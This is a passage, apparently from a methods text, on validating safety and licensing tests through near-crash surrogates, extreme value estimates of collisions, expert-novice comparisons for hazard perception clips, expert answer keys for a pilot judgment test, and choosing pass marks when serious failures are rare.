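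One explosion can't show that injury rates and explosions are unrelated across all refineries, and explosions are too rare for anyone to measure that relationship well. The reason to doubt the injury rate as a surrogate is that injuries and explosions have different causes, which BP could have recognized without waiting for a disaster. Leaks and over-pressures would have been better surrogates because they are more common than explosions and can lead directly to them.

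### Near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes

Near-crashes are closer to the real outcome than most surrogates. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded ordinary driving with cameras and sensors in people's cars. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) defined a near-crash as an event in which someone had to make a rapid evasive maneuver to avoid a crash. They proposed that near-crashes should have the same or similar causes as crashes, and that the two should rise and fall together across settings.

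Drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. In a model that used only each driver's number of near-crashes, each additional near-crash multiplied the expected number of crashes by 1.23. The model predicts about 0.1 crashes during the study for a driver with no near-crashes and about 0.8 for a driver with ten. Some of that increase may reflect how much people drove, since the model didn't include mileage.

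As in Heinrich's case, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes wasn't constant. It varied with traffic density, road shape and surface condition. A researcher who compared wet and dry roads by near-crashes alone could therefore misjudge how much their crash risk differs. When Guo and colleagues combined near-crashes with crashes, the estimates were more precise, but every risk factor they assessed looked less dangerous than it did from crashes alone. They concluded that the combined figure is a lower bound on the true risk. A lower bound is useful for identifying large risks, but this one comes from a single study with 68 crashes and may not hold elsewhere.

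Crashes and near-crashes differed most in how drivers reacted. Drivers tried to avoid the collision in 95 percent of near-crashes but 66 percent of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because an event with no evasive maneuver can't be a near-crash. But it means near-crashes, like hard stops, mostly leave out drivers who never notice the danger.

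Jonasson and Rootzén reanalyzed the 100-Car data in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) and found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes and near-crashes in which the driver hit, or almost hit, the vehicle in front. They concluded that these crashes, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance for traffic safety. The 100-Car study counted any measurable contact at any speed as a crash, so even a strong link between near-crashes and crashes would not establish a link between near-crashes and deaths.

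Newer data have not settled that question. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a much larger driving study. It found near-crashes useful for studying events of moderate and high severity, but left extreme crashes to future research.

### Estimating collisions from near-collisions

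Extreme value methods estimate how often collisions happen without assuming a fixed ratio. They use a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision, such as time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Most encounters have a comfortable margin, a few have less than a second, and a collision has zero. The researcher fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to zero.

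There are two common ways to choose those encounters. In the block maxima method, the researcher divides the recording into blocks, such as traffic-light cycles, and keeps the closest encounter in each. In the peak-over-threshold method, the researcher keeps every encounter closer than some threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a set of measurements. The estimated chance that an encounter closer than u ends in a collision is:

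R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ describes how spread out the closest encounters are, and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the curve stops at σ/|ξ| seconds beyond the threshold. If it stops before reaching zero seconds, the estimated chance of a collision is zero.

The result can depend heavily on ξ. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) applied the method to simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds. At one intersection, u was 1.6 seconds, σ was 0.58 and ξ was −0.34, which gives about 3 collisions in 10,000 close encounters. With the same u and σ, a ξ of −0.30 gives about 29 in 10,000, and a ξ of −0.37 gives none. A researcher would need a great many close encounters to estimate ξ that precisely.

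In a driving simulator, the method predicted collisions accurately in one experiment but not in a second. Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, had data on 100 drivers overtaking on two-lane roads, with 463 near-collisions and 9 head-on collisions. Their block maxima model, fitted without the collisions, predicted a collision rate of 0.0179 per close encounter, and the observed rate was 0.0191. They then applied their models to a second experiment with 100 other drivers and somewhat different traffic speeds. It also had 9 collisions, but the four models predicted 1.4, 3.0, 3.4 and 16.3.

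The peak-over-threshold estimates also depended on the threshold. When Farah and Azevedo changed it from 0.25 to 1.5 seconds, the estimated chance of a collision per overtaking maneuver fell from 0.0063 to 0.0005. They could tell that 0.25 seconds was the better choice because they knew the true rate was 0.0070. Someone using the method because no collisions have happened yet would not know the true rate.

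Comparisons with real crashes have mixed results. Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, used four days of video from each of three intersections in Queensland to estimate rear-end crashes over five years. They estimated 4.7, 10.4 and 6 crashes, and the records showed 6, 16 and 9. The estimates put the intersections in the right order, but each was too low. Their 95 percent intervals ran from zero to about 30, which is so wide that the comparison was a weak test of the method.

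The Leeds comparison has a similar weakness, because the five intersections had only 17 recorded crashes in three years. All five predictions fell within the intervals for the real crash rates when Liu and colleagues averaged separate estimates from five simulation runs, but only three did when they pooled the runs before fitting the curve. A simulation can also produce realistic near misses without producing realistic crashes. Counting the crashes between simulated drivers directly gave zero at some intersections and 47,304 a year at one where the real figure was under three.

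The method failed worst in Dhaka. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) covers nine intersections where police had recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes in five years. The standard formula estimated 388,392 crashes. Pedestrians in Dhaka routinely cross through very small gaps in traffic, so a narrow margin there is often deliberate rather than a failure to notice danger. Anowar and colleagues subtracted a baseline for this habitual risk, which brought their preferred model's estimate down to 41. Other versions of the model gave between 0 and 698. They recommend recalibrating a cutoff used in the adjustment for each new location, but a researcher without crash records would have little to calibrate it against.

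Extending the curve to zero assumes that collisions are the far end of the same process that produces near-collisions. This is doubtful if many crashes involve drivers who never react. More data would reduce random error but not the error caused by a wrong assumption. Songchitruksa calculated in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash records, which would greatly shorten data collection where the assumption holds. Researchers have since used extreme value methods to forecast rare failures of AI models, where the same assumption needs checking.

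### A procedure for checking a surrogate

Suppose a licensing authority wants to validate a new hazard perception test against hard stops, which insurers record through a phone app. It should begin by drawing the causal path it assumes. Drivers with low scores notice hazards late, so they have to brake hard more often, and sometimes braking hard isn't enough to prevent a crash. The authority can check each step. For example, dashcam footage would show how many hard stops follow late noticing.

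The authority should then look for crashes that happen without the surrogate, a hard stop. Reading the files on past fatal crashes is a good way to find them, even if there are too few for statistics. Some drivers will have been asleep or looking at a phone and never braked. In the 100-Car study, drivers who didn't react accounted for a third of crashes. If the same is true here, a program that halved both hard stops and the crashes in which drivers react would reduce all crashes by only about a third. The authority would need a separate measure for crashes without a reaction, such as drifting out of the lane.

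The authority should next test whether the link holds across bus companies. If several companies introduce hazard training at different times, it can compare each company's change in hard stops with its change in injury crashes per mile. If hard stops are a good surrogate, the companies that reduce them the most should also have the largest fall in crashes. The authority should give more weight to companies with more crashes, because a company with only a few will add mostly noise. A weak relationship may only mean that there were too few crashes to detect a stronger one. But if hard stops fall sharply across all the companies and the crash rate stays level over several hundred crashes, the surrogate is probably poor.

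Finally, the authority should watch for people who improve the surrogate without improving the real outcome. Once an insurer charges more for hard braking, drivers have a reason to run a light that has just turned red, or to leave the phone at home. Refinery managers whose bonuses depend on injury rates have a similar reason to discourage workers from reporting injuries. The authority should therefore collect its validation data before anyone is rewarded or penalized for hard stops, and repeat the comparison with crashes afterward. It should also track a measure that drivers can't improve in the same way, such as repair claims from other people's insurers.

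## Using expertise as the standard: group comparisons and expert answer keys

When crashes are too rare to use as the standard and no surrogate is good enough, a validator can use expertise instead. In a known-groups comparison, the validator gives the test to people who should differ in the skill, such as learners and experienced drivers, and checks whether the more skilled group scores higher. If the test offers a choice of responses, the validator can also build an expert key, which counts the responses recommended by a panel of experts as correct. Either method needs only a few hundred people. But both assume that experience or expert opinion is a reliable guide to safety, which isn't always true. For example, supervisors' ratings of newly trained doctors did not predict patient deaths.

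### Experienced drivers and learners

The British hazard perception test used computer-generated clips for ten years before anyone validated them. Researchers had validated the filmed clips that these replaced, but redrawing a scene can make its clues too obvious or too faint. In 2025 TRL, working for the agency that runs the test, compared how experienced drivers and learners responded to a sample of the computer-generated clips.

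TRL describes a link with collisions as the "gold standard" for such a test, but finding that link typically takes thousands of drivers and at least 6 to 12 months. TRL instead tested 105 people who had held a license for at least ten years and 73 learners, most of whom had never driven on a road. The main analysis used 16 clips containing 18 hazards. The score for each hazard was the percentage of its scoring window that remained when the person first pressed the key, so someone who pressed a quarter of the way through scored 75.

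Experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and learners 48.3 (P = 0.003). Both groups responded in time to about the same share of hazards (86 percent for experienced drivers and 84 percent for learners), so the difference was mainly in how early they pressed.

The two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. One of TRL's statistical tests in effect compared every experienced driver with every learner, for a total of 7,665 pairs. The experienced driver scored higher in about 60 percent of them, compared with the 50 percent expected if experience made no difference. The clips therefore distinguish the groups on average, but one person's score is a poor guide to which group they belong to.

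Learners outscored experienced drivers on two of the 18 hazards, by 69.9 to 64.3 on one and 44.6 to 31.8 on the other. TRL doesn't report the spread of scores on individual hazards. If the standard deviation was about 30 points, chance could easily explain the smaller reversal, but the larger one would be nearly three standard errors from zero. The clip with the larger reversal shows several unusual things at once, and TRL speculates that learners recognized the combination from their training materials. If so, the clip gives people who have practiced for the test an advantage over people who have driven for years. TRL recommends checking both clips with larger samples and considering replacements if the pattern persists.

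Even a clear difference between groups is weak evidence of what a test measures. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, describes a hypothetical suturing test that actually measures sterile technique. Senior doctors would outscore students, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the test measured suturing. A quiz about car insurance would probably separate TRL's two groups better than the clips did. The groups also differed in average age (42.0 and 22.9). Older people aren't usually faster at pressing keys, so reaction speed is unlikely to explain the result, but other age-related differences might contribute.

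Comparing experts with novices is a popular way to validate a test because it is easy. In a review of 417 studies of simulation-based tests, described in *Validation of educational assessments*, 306 made this comparison, and 138 of those reported no other validity evidence. Newer studies still use the method. For example, *Validating the virtual*, a study of an ultrasound simulator for ear, nose and throat doctors, treated a significant difference between experts and novices on a measure as evidence of its validity.

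### Learners who have trained for the test

A licensing test has to distinguish safer learners from more dangerous ones, and nearly all of them are inexperienced. TRL's comparison doesn't directly show whether the test can do this. Its learners were also at an unusually early stage. Two-thirds had done less than ten hours of preparation for the hazard perception test, whereas *Cohort II* found that 96 percent of candidates had used preparation materials by the time they took it.

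TRL worried about "saturation of training". Learners now practice on hazard clips, while drivers who qualified before the hazard test began in late 2002 never had to. An experienced driver may therefore have better judgment on the road but less practice at the task. This difference in practice was one proposed explanation for an earlier study's finding that experienced motorcyclists responded later than novices unless they had taken advanced training.

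To check, TRL compared experienced drivers who had passed before 2003 with those who had passed later, and found no significant difference. This is only slightly reassuring, because the groups were small and the drivers who had missed the training had been driving longer, which could have made up for it.

In TRL's early trial, learners caught up with experienced drivers after a few hours of training, so a known-groups comparison with fully prepared learners might find no difference. Only the learners' later driving would show whether the training had given them a skill that normally takes years to acquire or had just taught them to do well on clips.

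TRL recommends checking all new clips by the same method. It also recommends following samples of candidates after the test, perhaps by surveying them about collisions, and relating their collisions to their scores. The agency already has the scores, so it would mainly need to collect the crash data. Police records would avoid the dropout that affected *Cohort II*, but would leave out minor crashes.

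### When experienced people don't score higher

*Validation of educational assessments* treats a failed comparison between experts and novices as much stronger evidence than a successful one. Experts can score higher for many reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, but if they don't score higher on a skill that should grow with experience, the test is probably flawed.

Ventsislavova's *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries* reviews several such failures. In a 2019 experiment, Ventsislavova and colleagues showed 153 drivers from China, Spain and the UK clips filmed in all three countries. Experienced drivers did no better than novices in any national group. Chinese drivers were the slowest to respond and rated the clips as the least hazardous.

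A second group of 153 drivers watched the same clips, but each clip stopped just before the hazard developed, and the driver had to predict what would happen next. Experienced drivers outscored novices on this hazard prediction test in all three national groups, and nationality made no difference. In Lithuania, novices who scored higher on a similar test had been in fewer crashes.

Ventsislavova concludes that the usual test mixes noticing a hazard with deciding that it is serious enough to press the button. People who drive in heavy, unpredictable traffic may notice a hazard just as early but wait longer before responding. Ventsislavova treats this delay as a bias, which it is in a test of noticing. It is less clearly a bias in a test of judgment, because judgment includes deciding when a danger calls for action, and a driver who notices a child early but brakes too late is still dangerous.

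Failing to find a difference between groups is strong evidence against a test only if the study was large enough to detect one. TRL found a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The 2019 experiment had about a three in four chance of detecting a difference that size across all 153 drivers, but only a little over a one in three chance among the 52 British drivers, who were split about evenly by experience. The overall failure should therefore be taken seriously, but the British result alone is weak evidence against the test.

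### Building a key from experts' first choices

A hazard clip shows whether someone notices a danger in time. Testing what a person would do about it requires a standard for the best response, usually an expert key. In *Evaluating the Decision-Making Skills of General Aviation Pilots* (1998), Driskill, Weissmuller and colleagues describe how they built one for the FAA. Their test is a situational judgment test, which describes a situation and asks the candidate to choose, rate or rank possible responses.

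The researchers started with stories from a national FAA survey in which pilots described dangerous flights and the lessons they learned, such as never letting a passenger override your judgment. They matched these lessons with accident and incident summaries from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). After senior pilots reviewed the draft scenarios, 51 remained. Each involved a rented Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. The researchers invented six airports so that nobody would benefit from local knowledge.

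Each scenario offered four plausible responses. In one scenario, the pilot is about to fly a boss to a court appearance when the boss leans out of the aircraft, vomits and says "Let's go." The pilot can take off anyway, go back for airsick bags, wait until the boss reports being well enough, or cancel the flight.

The researchers then recruited 31 experts whose work or habits showed a particular interest in safety, including FAA staff, university flight instructors and people attending a safety seminar. They had flown almost 5,000 hours on average. They ranked the four responses from best to worst for a private pilot who had about 500 hours and wasn't qualified to fly by instruments alone, and estimated how risky each response would be. The response the panel ranked first became the correct answer. In the scenario with the boss, it was to cancel the flight.

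Finally, the researchers mailed the test to about 1,000 private pilots, and 246 replied. Each pilot's score was the number of scenarios, out of 51, in which their first choice matched the key. Scores ranged from 6 to 44 and averaged 27.2, compared with about 13 for random choices.

The instructions told pilots that this was not a test and had no right or wrong answers. That probably made their replies more honest, since they had no reason to hide what they would do. If the same questions decided who got a license, candidates would have a reason to choose whatever they thought the examiner wanted.

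### Agreement and stability

Two experts' rankings correlated only .44 on average, but Driskill and colleagues reported a stability of .93 for the panel as a whole. Stability here means the correlation to expect between this panel's average rankings and those of another panel of the same kind and size. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both figures can be right:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two experts, k is the number of experts, and R is the stability of their average. We can divide each expert's rankings into a part that all the experts share and a part peculiar to that expert. If r is .44, the shared part accounts for 44 percent of the variation and the individual part for 56 percent. The formula works because averaging leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the individual variation by k.

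To save time, the researchers gave each expert only 33 scenarios, so most scenarios had rankings from about 16 experts. Averaging across 16 experts reduces the individual variation from 56 to 3.5, which gives a stability of 44/(44 + 3.5) = .93. If all 31 experts had ranked every scenario, stability would have been .96.

Adding experts is therefore an easy way to get high stability. Driskill and colleagues would have accepted an average agreement as low as .20, which still gives a stability of .89 with 31 experts. A reader who sees only the panel's stability could easily think that the experts nearly always agreed.

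Neither figure shows that the panel is right, because experts can share the same mistakes. If every flight instructor had learned the same wrong response to engine trouble, both agreement and stability would rise. In a small example from the study, none of the experts commented that some scenarios had the pilot cruising at an altitude contrary to recommended procedure. None of the 246 pilots did either, and the researchers discovered the error only after collecting nearly all their data. Some experts may have noticed it and said nothing, because their task was to rank responses, not to look for mistakes in the scenarios.

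The formula also applies to test items, with k as the number of items. The consistency of the pilots' scores across the 51 scenarios was .75, which is adequate for research. This implies an average correlation between two scenarios of only about .06. A version with 14 similar scenarios would have a consistency of about .46, which is too low for deciding who gets a license.

### Warning signs in the pilots' answers

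In eight of the 51 scenarios, fewer than a quarter of the pilots chose the keyed answer, which is worse than random choice. Most pilots may have poor judgment in those situations, which is what a test should reveal, or the key may be wrong.

The discrimination index can help tell these apart. It is the share of high scorers who chose the keyed answer minus the share of low scorers who did. A good item has a clearly positive value. A negative value means that high scorers, who agreed with the experts more often overall, were less likely than low scorers to agree with them on that item. The table shows the three scenarios with negative values and two others for comparison.

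| Scenario | Keyed answer | Pilots choosing it | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss vomits before takeoff | Cancel the flight | 17% | .35 |
| Aircraft enters cloud without warning | Climb with wings level | 2% | .00 |
| Packing charts for a trip in good visibility | Take only the visual chart and flight plan | 28% | −.12 |
| Another aircraft is landing straight in | Fly farther and turn in behind it | 88% | −.08 |
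| Engine cylinder fails near the runways | Shut down and land on the crosswind runway | 80% | −.02 |

The scenario with the sick boss is difficult but works well, because the few pilots who chose to cancel tended to be high scorers. The three negative values are small. If the index compared the top and bottom 27 percent of pilots, as is customary, each is within about one and a half standard errors of zero. They show that these scenarios added nothing useful to the score, but not that the key is backward.

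A mismatch in the instructions may have weakened the chart scenario. The experts ranked responses for a pilot with no instrument qualification, but the pilots answered for themselves, and 30 percent of them had that qualification. The experts ranked always carrying a full set of instrument charts last, although this is a reasonable habit for someone qualified to use them. An instrument-qualified pilot could therefore lose a point for a sensible choice.

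The cloud scenario is more worrying because a wrong answer could kill someone. The pilot is cruising on a late evening flight, well above the minimum safe altitude, and suddenly can't see out. The experts preferred a straight climb to get above the cloud. Their second choice was a level turn back toward clear air, which flight schools commonly teach. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the risk of the climb at 33 and the turn at 50. They may have thought that a pilot who can't see the horizon could easily lose control in a turn.

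Only about five of the 246 pilots chose to climb, the answer the expert panel had keyed as correct. Either nearly all private pilots would make the wrong choice in a classic emergency, or the panel was wrong. The discrimination index can't show which, because with so few pilots choosing the keyed answer, it would be near zero either way.

Because a high scorer is someone who agrees with the rest of the key, the index can detect a single answer that doesn't fit the others but not an error shared by the whole key. If the experts are too cautious in every scenario, the most overcautious pilots will get the highest scores and every item will appear to work.

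An error in the answer key does more damage when instructors also teach from the test. Dillman and Lee (2006), in *Utilizing Situational Judgment Tests (SJT) for Pilot Decision-Making*, discuss these tests for college flight students, whose early lessons about decisions can last a whole career.

### Experience and agreement with the experts

Driskill and colleagues correlated scores with eight measures of flying experience. All eight correlations were negative, from −.03 for total night hours to −.15 for night hours in the past 60 days. Only two were statistically significant, and even the largest accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in scores. The measures also overlap, since pilots who fly more at night usually fly more overall, so eight negative results are much weaker evidence than they would be if the measures were independent.

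A validator who ran a known-groups comparison based on flying hours would have concluded that the test had failed. The experts whose answers formed the key had over eight times as many hours as the average pilot in the sample, but they can't serve as the experienced group in such a comparison because they would be scored against their own answers and so do well.

One explanation is that the test mostly measures caution. In 42 of the 51 scenarios, the keyed answer was the one the experts rated least risky. Pilots who fly a lot may take more risks because they are overconfident, in which case they deserve their lower scores. Or they may take more risks because they can handle situations that a 500-hour pilot can't, in which case the key is unfair to them. Another possible explanation is that experience does little to improve judgment. Earlier simulator studies found little relationship between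 pilots' experience and their decisions, and if that is generally true, flying hours are a poor standard for testing the key.

If experienced pilots with low scores are overconfident, they should have more accidents or close calls per flight hour than those with high scores, but not if they are simply more capable. Driskill and colleagues left this comparison to future research. They also warned that a pilot who chooses the safest course on paper may not take it under the pressures of a real flight.

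### Reaching consensus and scoring disagreement

The FAA's researchers averaged the experts' private rankings. A more formal way to combine opinions is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for technological forecasting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator shows them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again. The rounds usually continue until the experts reach an agreed level of consensus.

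Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to dominate the panel. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, researchers who use methods like Delphi assume that a group's view is better than an individual's because its members bring varied expertise and decide independently. But the second round weakens that independence. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, which used a modified Delphi method, notes criticism that Delphi forces consensus and doesn't let panelists explain their views.

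For an answer key, the experts' explanations may be more useful than their consensus. An expert who remembers that turning in cloud can make a pilot lose control gives the panel a reason to change its mind, while one who changes an answer only because the majority disagrees raises agreement without adding information. Suppose the second round raised the average correlation between the FAA's experts from .44 to .80. The Spearman-Brown formula would then give a stability of .98 for 16 experts, but that figure would no longer show how closely a separate panel would agree with this one, because the separate panel might have settled on a different answer in its own second round. A developer should therefore report the first-round agreement as well.

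Script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess reasoning under uncertainty, use disagreement among experts in the scoring instead of trying to remove it. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates how much it supports or undermines that option, usually on a five-point scale. Experts answer the same questions separately. An answer earns credit equal to the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

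The same scoring would work for the pilots' scenarios. Suppose 9 of 16 experts favored climbing out of the cloud, 6 favored turning back and 1 favored descending. Climbing would earn 1 point, turning back 0.67 and descending 0.11. The FAA's key would give 1 point for climbing and nothing for turning back, although over a third of the panel recommended it.

Partial credit is fairer where good pilots reasonably disagree. But if an expert misreads the question or holds a dangerous belief, the resulting answer also earns credit. A developer could ask experts to mark any response they consider unacceptable, and withhold credit for it until the disagreement has been discussed. If all 16 experts share a mistake, though, the mistaken answer still earns full credit.

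### Errors that experts share

Experts often share mistakes because they had similar training and read the same literature. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of .76 to .79 between experts' judgments in medicine and .82 to .96 in economic modeling, and concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile because each additional one contributes so little.

High correlations among experts' answers are a problem only if their errors correlate, which researchers can check only where the true answers are known. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels, each with at least ten experts, who had estimated quantities whose true values were known. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. Panels that disagreed more about their best guesses were better at judging their own uncertainty, but their average guesses tended to have larger errors, and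 neither relationship was strong.

The correlation between experts' errors in Cooke's panels averaged about .39, measured by where the true value fell within each expert's range of estimates. If individual errors are equally large and correlate ρ, the variance of the error in the average of k experts, as a fraction of one expert's, is:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ at .39 and 16 experts, this is .43, which is no better than the average of 2.3 experts whose errors are independent. Adding more experts cannot bring it below .39, the equivalent of about 2.6 independent experts. The Spearman-Brown formula, however, would show the panel becoming more and more stable as experts were added. Cooke's experts were estimating quantities, not choosing between actions, so the exact figure may not apply to a judgment test, but the two calculations will differ wherever experts share errors.

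Cooke recommends looking for better experts instead of more experts, and *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) explains one way to do this. The researcher asks experts questions from their own field whose answers are known, and gives more weight to those who do well. A later paper reports that across 49 panels, the typical best guess was wrong by an average of 3.8 times the true value when all experts had equal weight, and 2.2 times when better performers had more weight.

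The FAA could have tested its panel this way by asking what share of accidents in cloud were fatal, or how often engine failures followed particular symptoms. Good answers wouldn't prove good judgment, because an expert can know accident statistics and still give poor advice. But someone who badly misjudges which situations kill pilots is a doubtful choice to decide the safest response to them.

### Anchoring the key in accident investigations

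The developer can also check individual answers against accident investigations. The FAA's researchers took situations from accident records but relied on experts for the correct responses, although the same records could have provided evidence about the responses too. Driskill and colleagues cite a 1989 NTSB report on 361 accidents in which pilots flying by sight entered cloud or poor visibility. Where investigators could reconstruct the flight, their findings would show how many pilots had climbed, turned back, descended or carried on.

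Those numbers alone wouldn't identify the best response. If most pilots who crashed had tried to turn back, that might be because most pilots turn back, including those who survive. The developer also needs to know what pilots who didn't crash did. Hunter's survey suggests that this is possible, since dozens of its respondents had flown into cloud and could describe how they got out.

Suppose that of 100 pilots who crashed, 30 had climbed and 70 had turned back, and that of 100 who got out safely, 10 had climbed and 90 had turned back. The odds that a pilot had climbed would be 30/70 among those who crashed and 10/90 among those who got out safely, a ratio of 3.9. Because accidents are rare even among pilots who enter cloud, this odds ratio is close to the ratio of the accident risks, so climbing would appear almost four times as dangerous as turning back. The developer would have good reason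 to overrule the panel after checking that worse weather or less training among the pilots who climbed didn't explain the difference.

This design needs far fewer people than a study that follows pilots and waits for accidents, because it starts with past accidents. Its main weakness is that survivors may misremember their actions or may have tried several things in turn. Investigators also know how each flight ended, which can make an unlucky decision look like a bad one, as may have happened with the lawyers in Chicago and Snow's taxi drivers. To limit this bias, the developer can give reviewers only the facts up to the moment of decision, include flights that ended safely, and ask reviewers to rank the options before they learn the outcome.

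## Setting a pass mark when serious failures are rare

An expert key turns a candidate's answers into a score, but a licensing authority must still decide what score is too low for a license. If serious failures are rare, nearly everyone below the pass mark would have been safe, even though low scorers may well be more dangerous on average.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a license and 100 of them will cause a serious accident. The test fails 90 percent of those 100 and passes 95 percent of everyone else, which makes it much more accurate than the hazard perception tests that researchers have compared with crashes.

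| Result | Will cause a serious accident | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Pass | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 1.8 percent of the people who fail are dangerous, so the authority refuses about 55 safe drivers for each dangerous one. The score is still highly informative, because people who fail are almost 170 times as likely to cause a serious accident as those who pass.

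The general argument comes from Meehl and Rosen's (1955) paper on psychologists' diagnoses, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. An authority would judge 99,900 of the 100,000 candidates correctly by passing everyone, but only 94,995 by using the test.

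Using the test increases the number of correct decisions only if more dangerous people than safe people fail it:

P × sensitivity > (1 − P) × false positive rate

P is the base rate, sensitivity is the share of dangerous candidates who fail, and the false positive rate is the share of safe candidates who fail. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 90 percent, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09 percent, but in the example it is 5 percent.

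Meehl and Rosen complained that reports on psychological tests almost never gave base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with the probability that someone who shows the sign has the condition. In the driving example, the sensitivity is 90 percent and that probability is 1.8 percent.

A test can therefore be efficient in one population and inefficient in another. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives figures for the F scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to detect exaggerated symptoms. Where the base rate of exaggeration is 45 percent, a cutoff of 90 classifies 82 percent of people correctly, compared with 55 percent for assuming that nobody is exaggerating. Where the base rate is 16 percent, the same cutoff classifies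 74 percent correctly, compared with 84 percent for the assumption.

Employers usually have an easier task than licensing authorities. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, a teaching text on personnel selection, explains that a test improves selection most when about half the applicants would do well and the employer hires only a few. *Situational judgement test validity for selection* (Webster, Paton and colleagues, 2020) found an average correlation of .32 between medical situational judgment tests and later measures such as supervisors' ratings. If scores and performance both follow normal curves, a correlation of .32 lets an employer who hires the top fifth raise the share of satisfactory employees from 50 to 68 percent. A test helps a licensing authority less because most candidates would be safe and the authority intends to pass most of them.

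### Misconduct among medical students

*Situational judgement test performance and subsequent misconduct in medical students* (Tiffin, Sanger and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,910 students at 36 UK medical schools who had taken a situational judgment test when they applied in 2013. The test asked them to rate responses to situations involving integrity, teamwork and other people's perspectives. During their studies, 210 (3 percent) faced disciplinary action.

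Each additional standard deviation on the test was associated with 20 percent lower odds of disciplinary action (interval 8 to 31 percent). The association remained after adjustment for school grades and cognitive test scores, so the test gave medical schools some information they didn't already have.

It was a weak filter, though. The area under the ROC curve was 0.58, which means that if we randomly pick one student who was disciplined and one who wasn't, the disciplined student has the lower score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

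Tiffin and colleagues also looked for a natural pass mark, a score below which the risk rose sharply, and found none. They could easily have missed one, because few students with very low scores had entered medical school.

| Score band | Disciplined, among students who entered | Disciplined, among all applicants (partly simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 1.97% | 2.75% |
| 2 | 3.15% | 4.05% |
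| 3 | 3.78% | 5.49% |
| 4 (lowest) | 5.99% | 9.51% |

Some UK medical schools reject every applicant in the lowest band. The study estimates that if every school did this, they would reject 1,380 low-risk applicants to keep out 145 who would have faced disciplinary action, a ratio of about ten to one.

Only about 13 of those 145 were students in the lowest band who entered medical school and then faced disciplinary action. The other 130 or so never entered the schools in the study, and the researchers simulated their outcomes from cognitive scores and demographic data. Among students who entered, the ratio is about 16 to one. Rejected applicants may be riskier, as the simulation assumes, but nobody has observed them as medical students. Excluding the lowest band from those who entered would have removed only about 6 percent of the students who faced disciplinary action.

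### Weighing a wrong rejection against a missed failure

Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Few people would say that refusing a safe driver a license is as bad as a serious accident. Let H be the number of wrong rejections that would be as bad as one missed failure. If p is a candidate's probability of failure, the authority should reject the candidate when:

p / (1 − p) > 1 / H

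*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive prostate cancer exceeds 10 percent. A 10 percent risk means odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

An assessor can also calculate H from the costs of the four outcomes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a detected one 15, an unneeded intervention 5, and leaving a healthy person alone 0. Missing the disease costs 80 more than detecting it, and an unneeded intervention costs 5 more than leaving a healthy person alone. H is therefore 80/5, or 16, and intervention is worthwhile when the risk is above 1 in 17, or 5.9 percent.

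In the driving example, the odds of a serious accident among people who fail are 90 to 4,995, or about 1 to 56. Refusing them licenses is worthwhile if a serious accident is more than about 56 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If it is more than about 9,500 times as bad, even the people who pass are too dangerous to license. The test is useful only between those two values. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the same structure for doctors, who should test only when the probability of disease is too high to ignore and too low to justify treatment without a test.

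Even a weak test can be useful within such a range. One hypothetical test in the guide by Vickers and colleagues detects only 40 percent of aggressive prostate cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of other men. One man in ten has such a cancer. They compare strategies by net benefit:

net benefit = true positives − false positives / H

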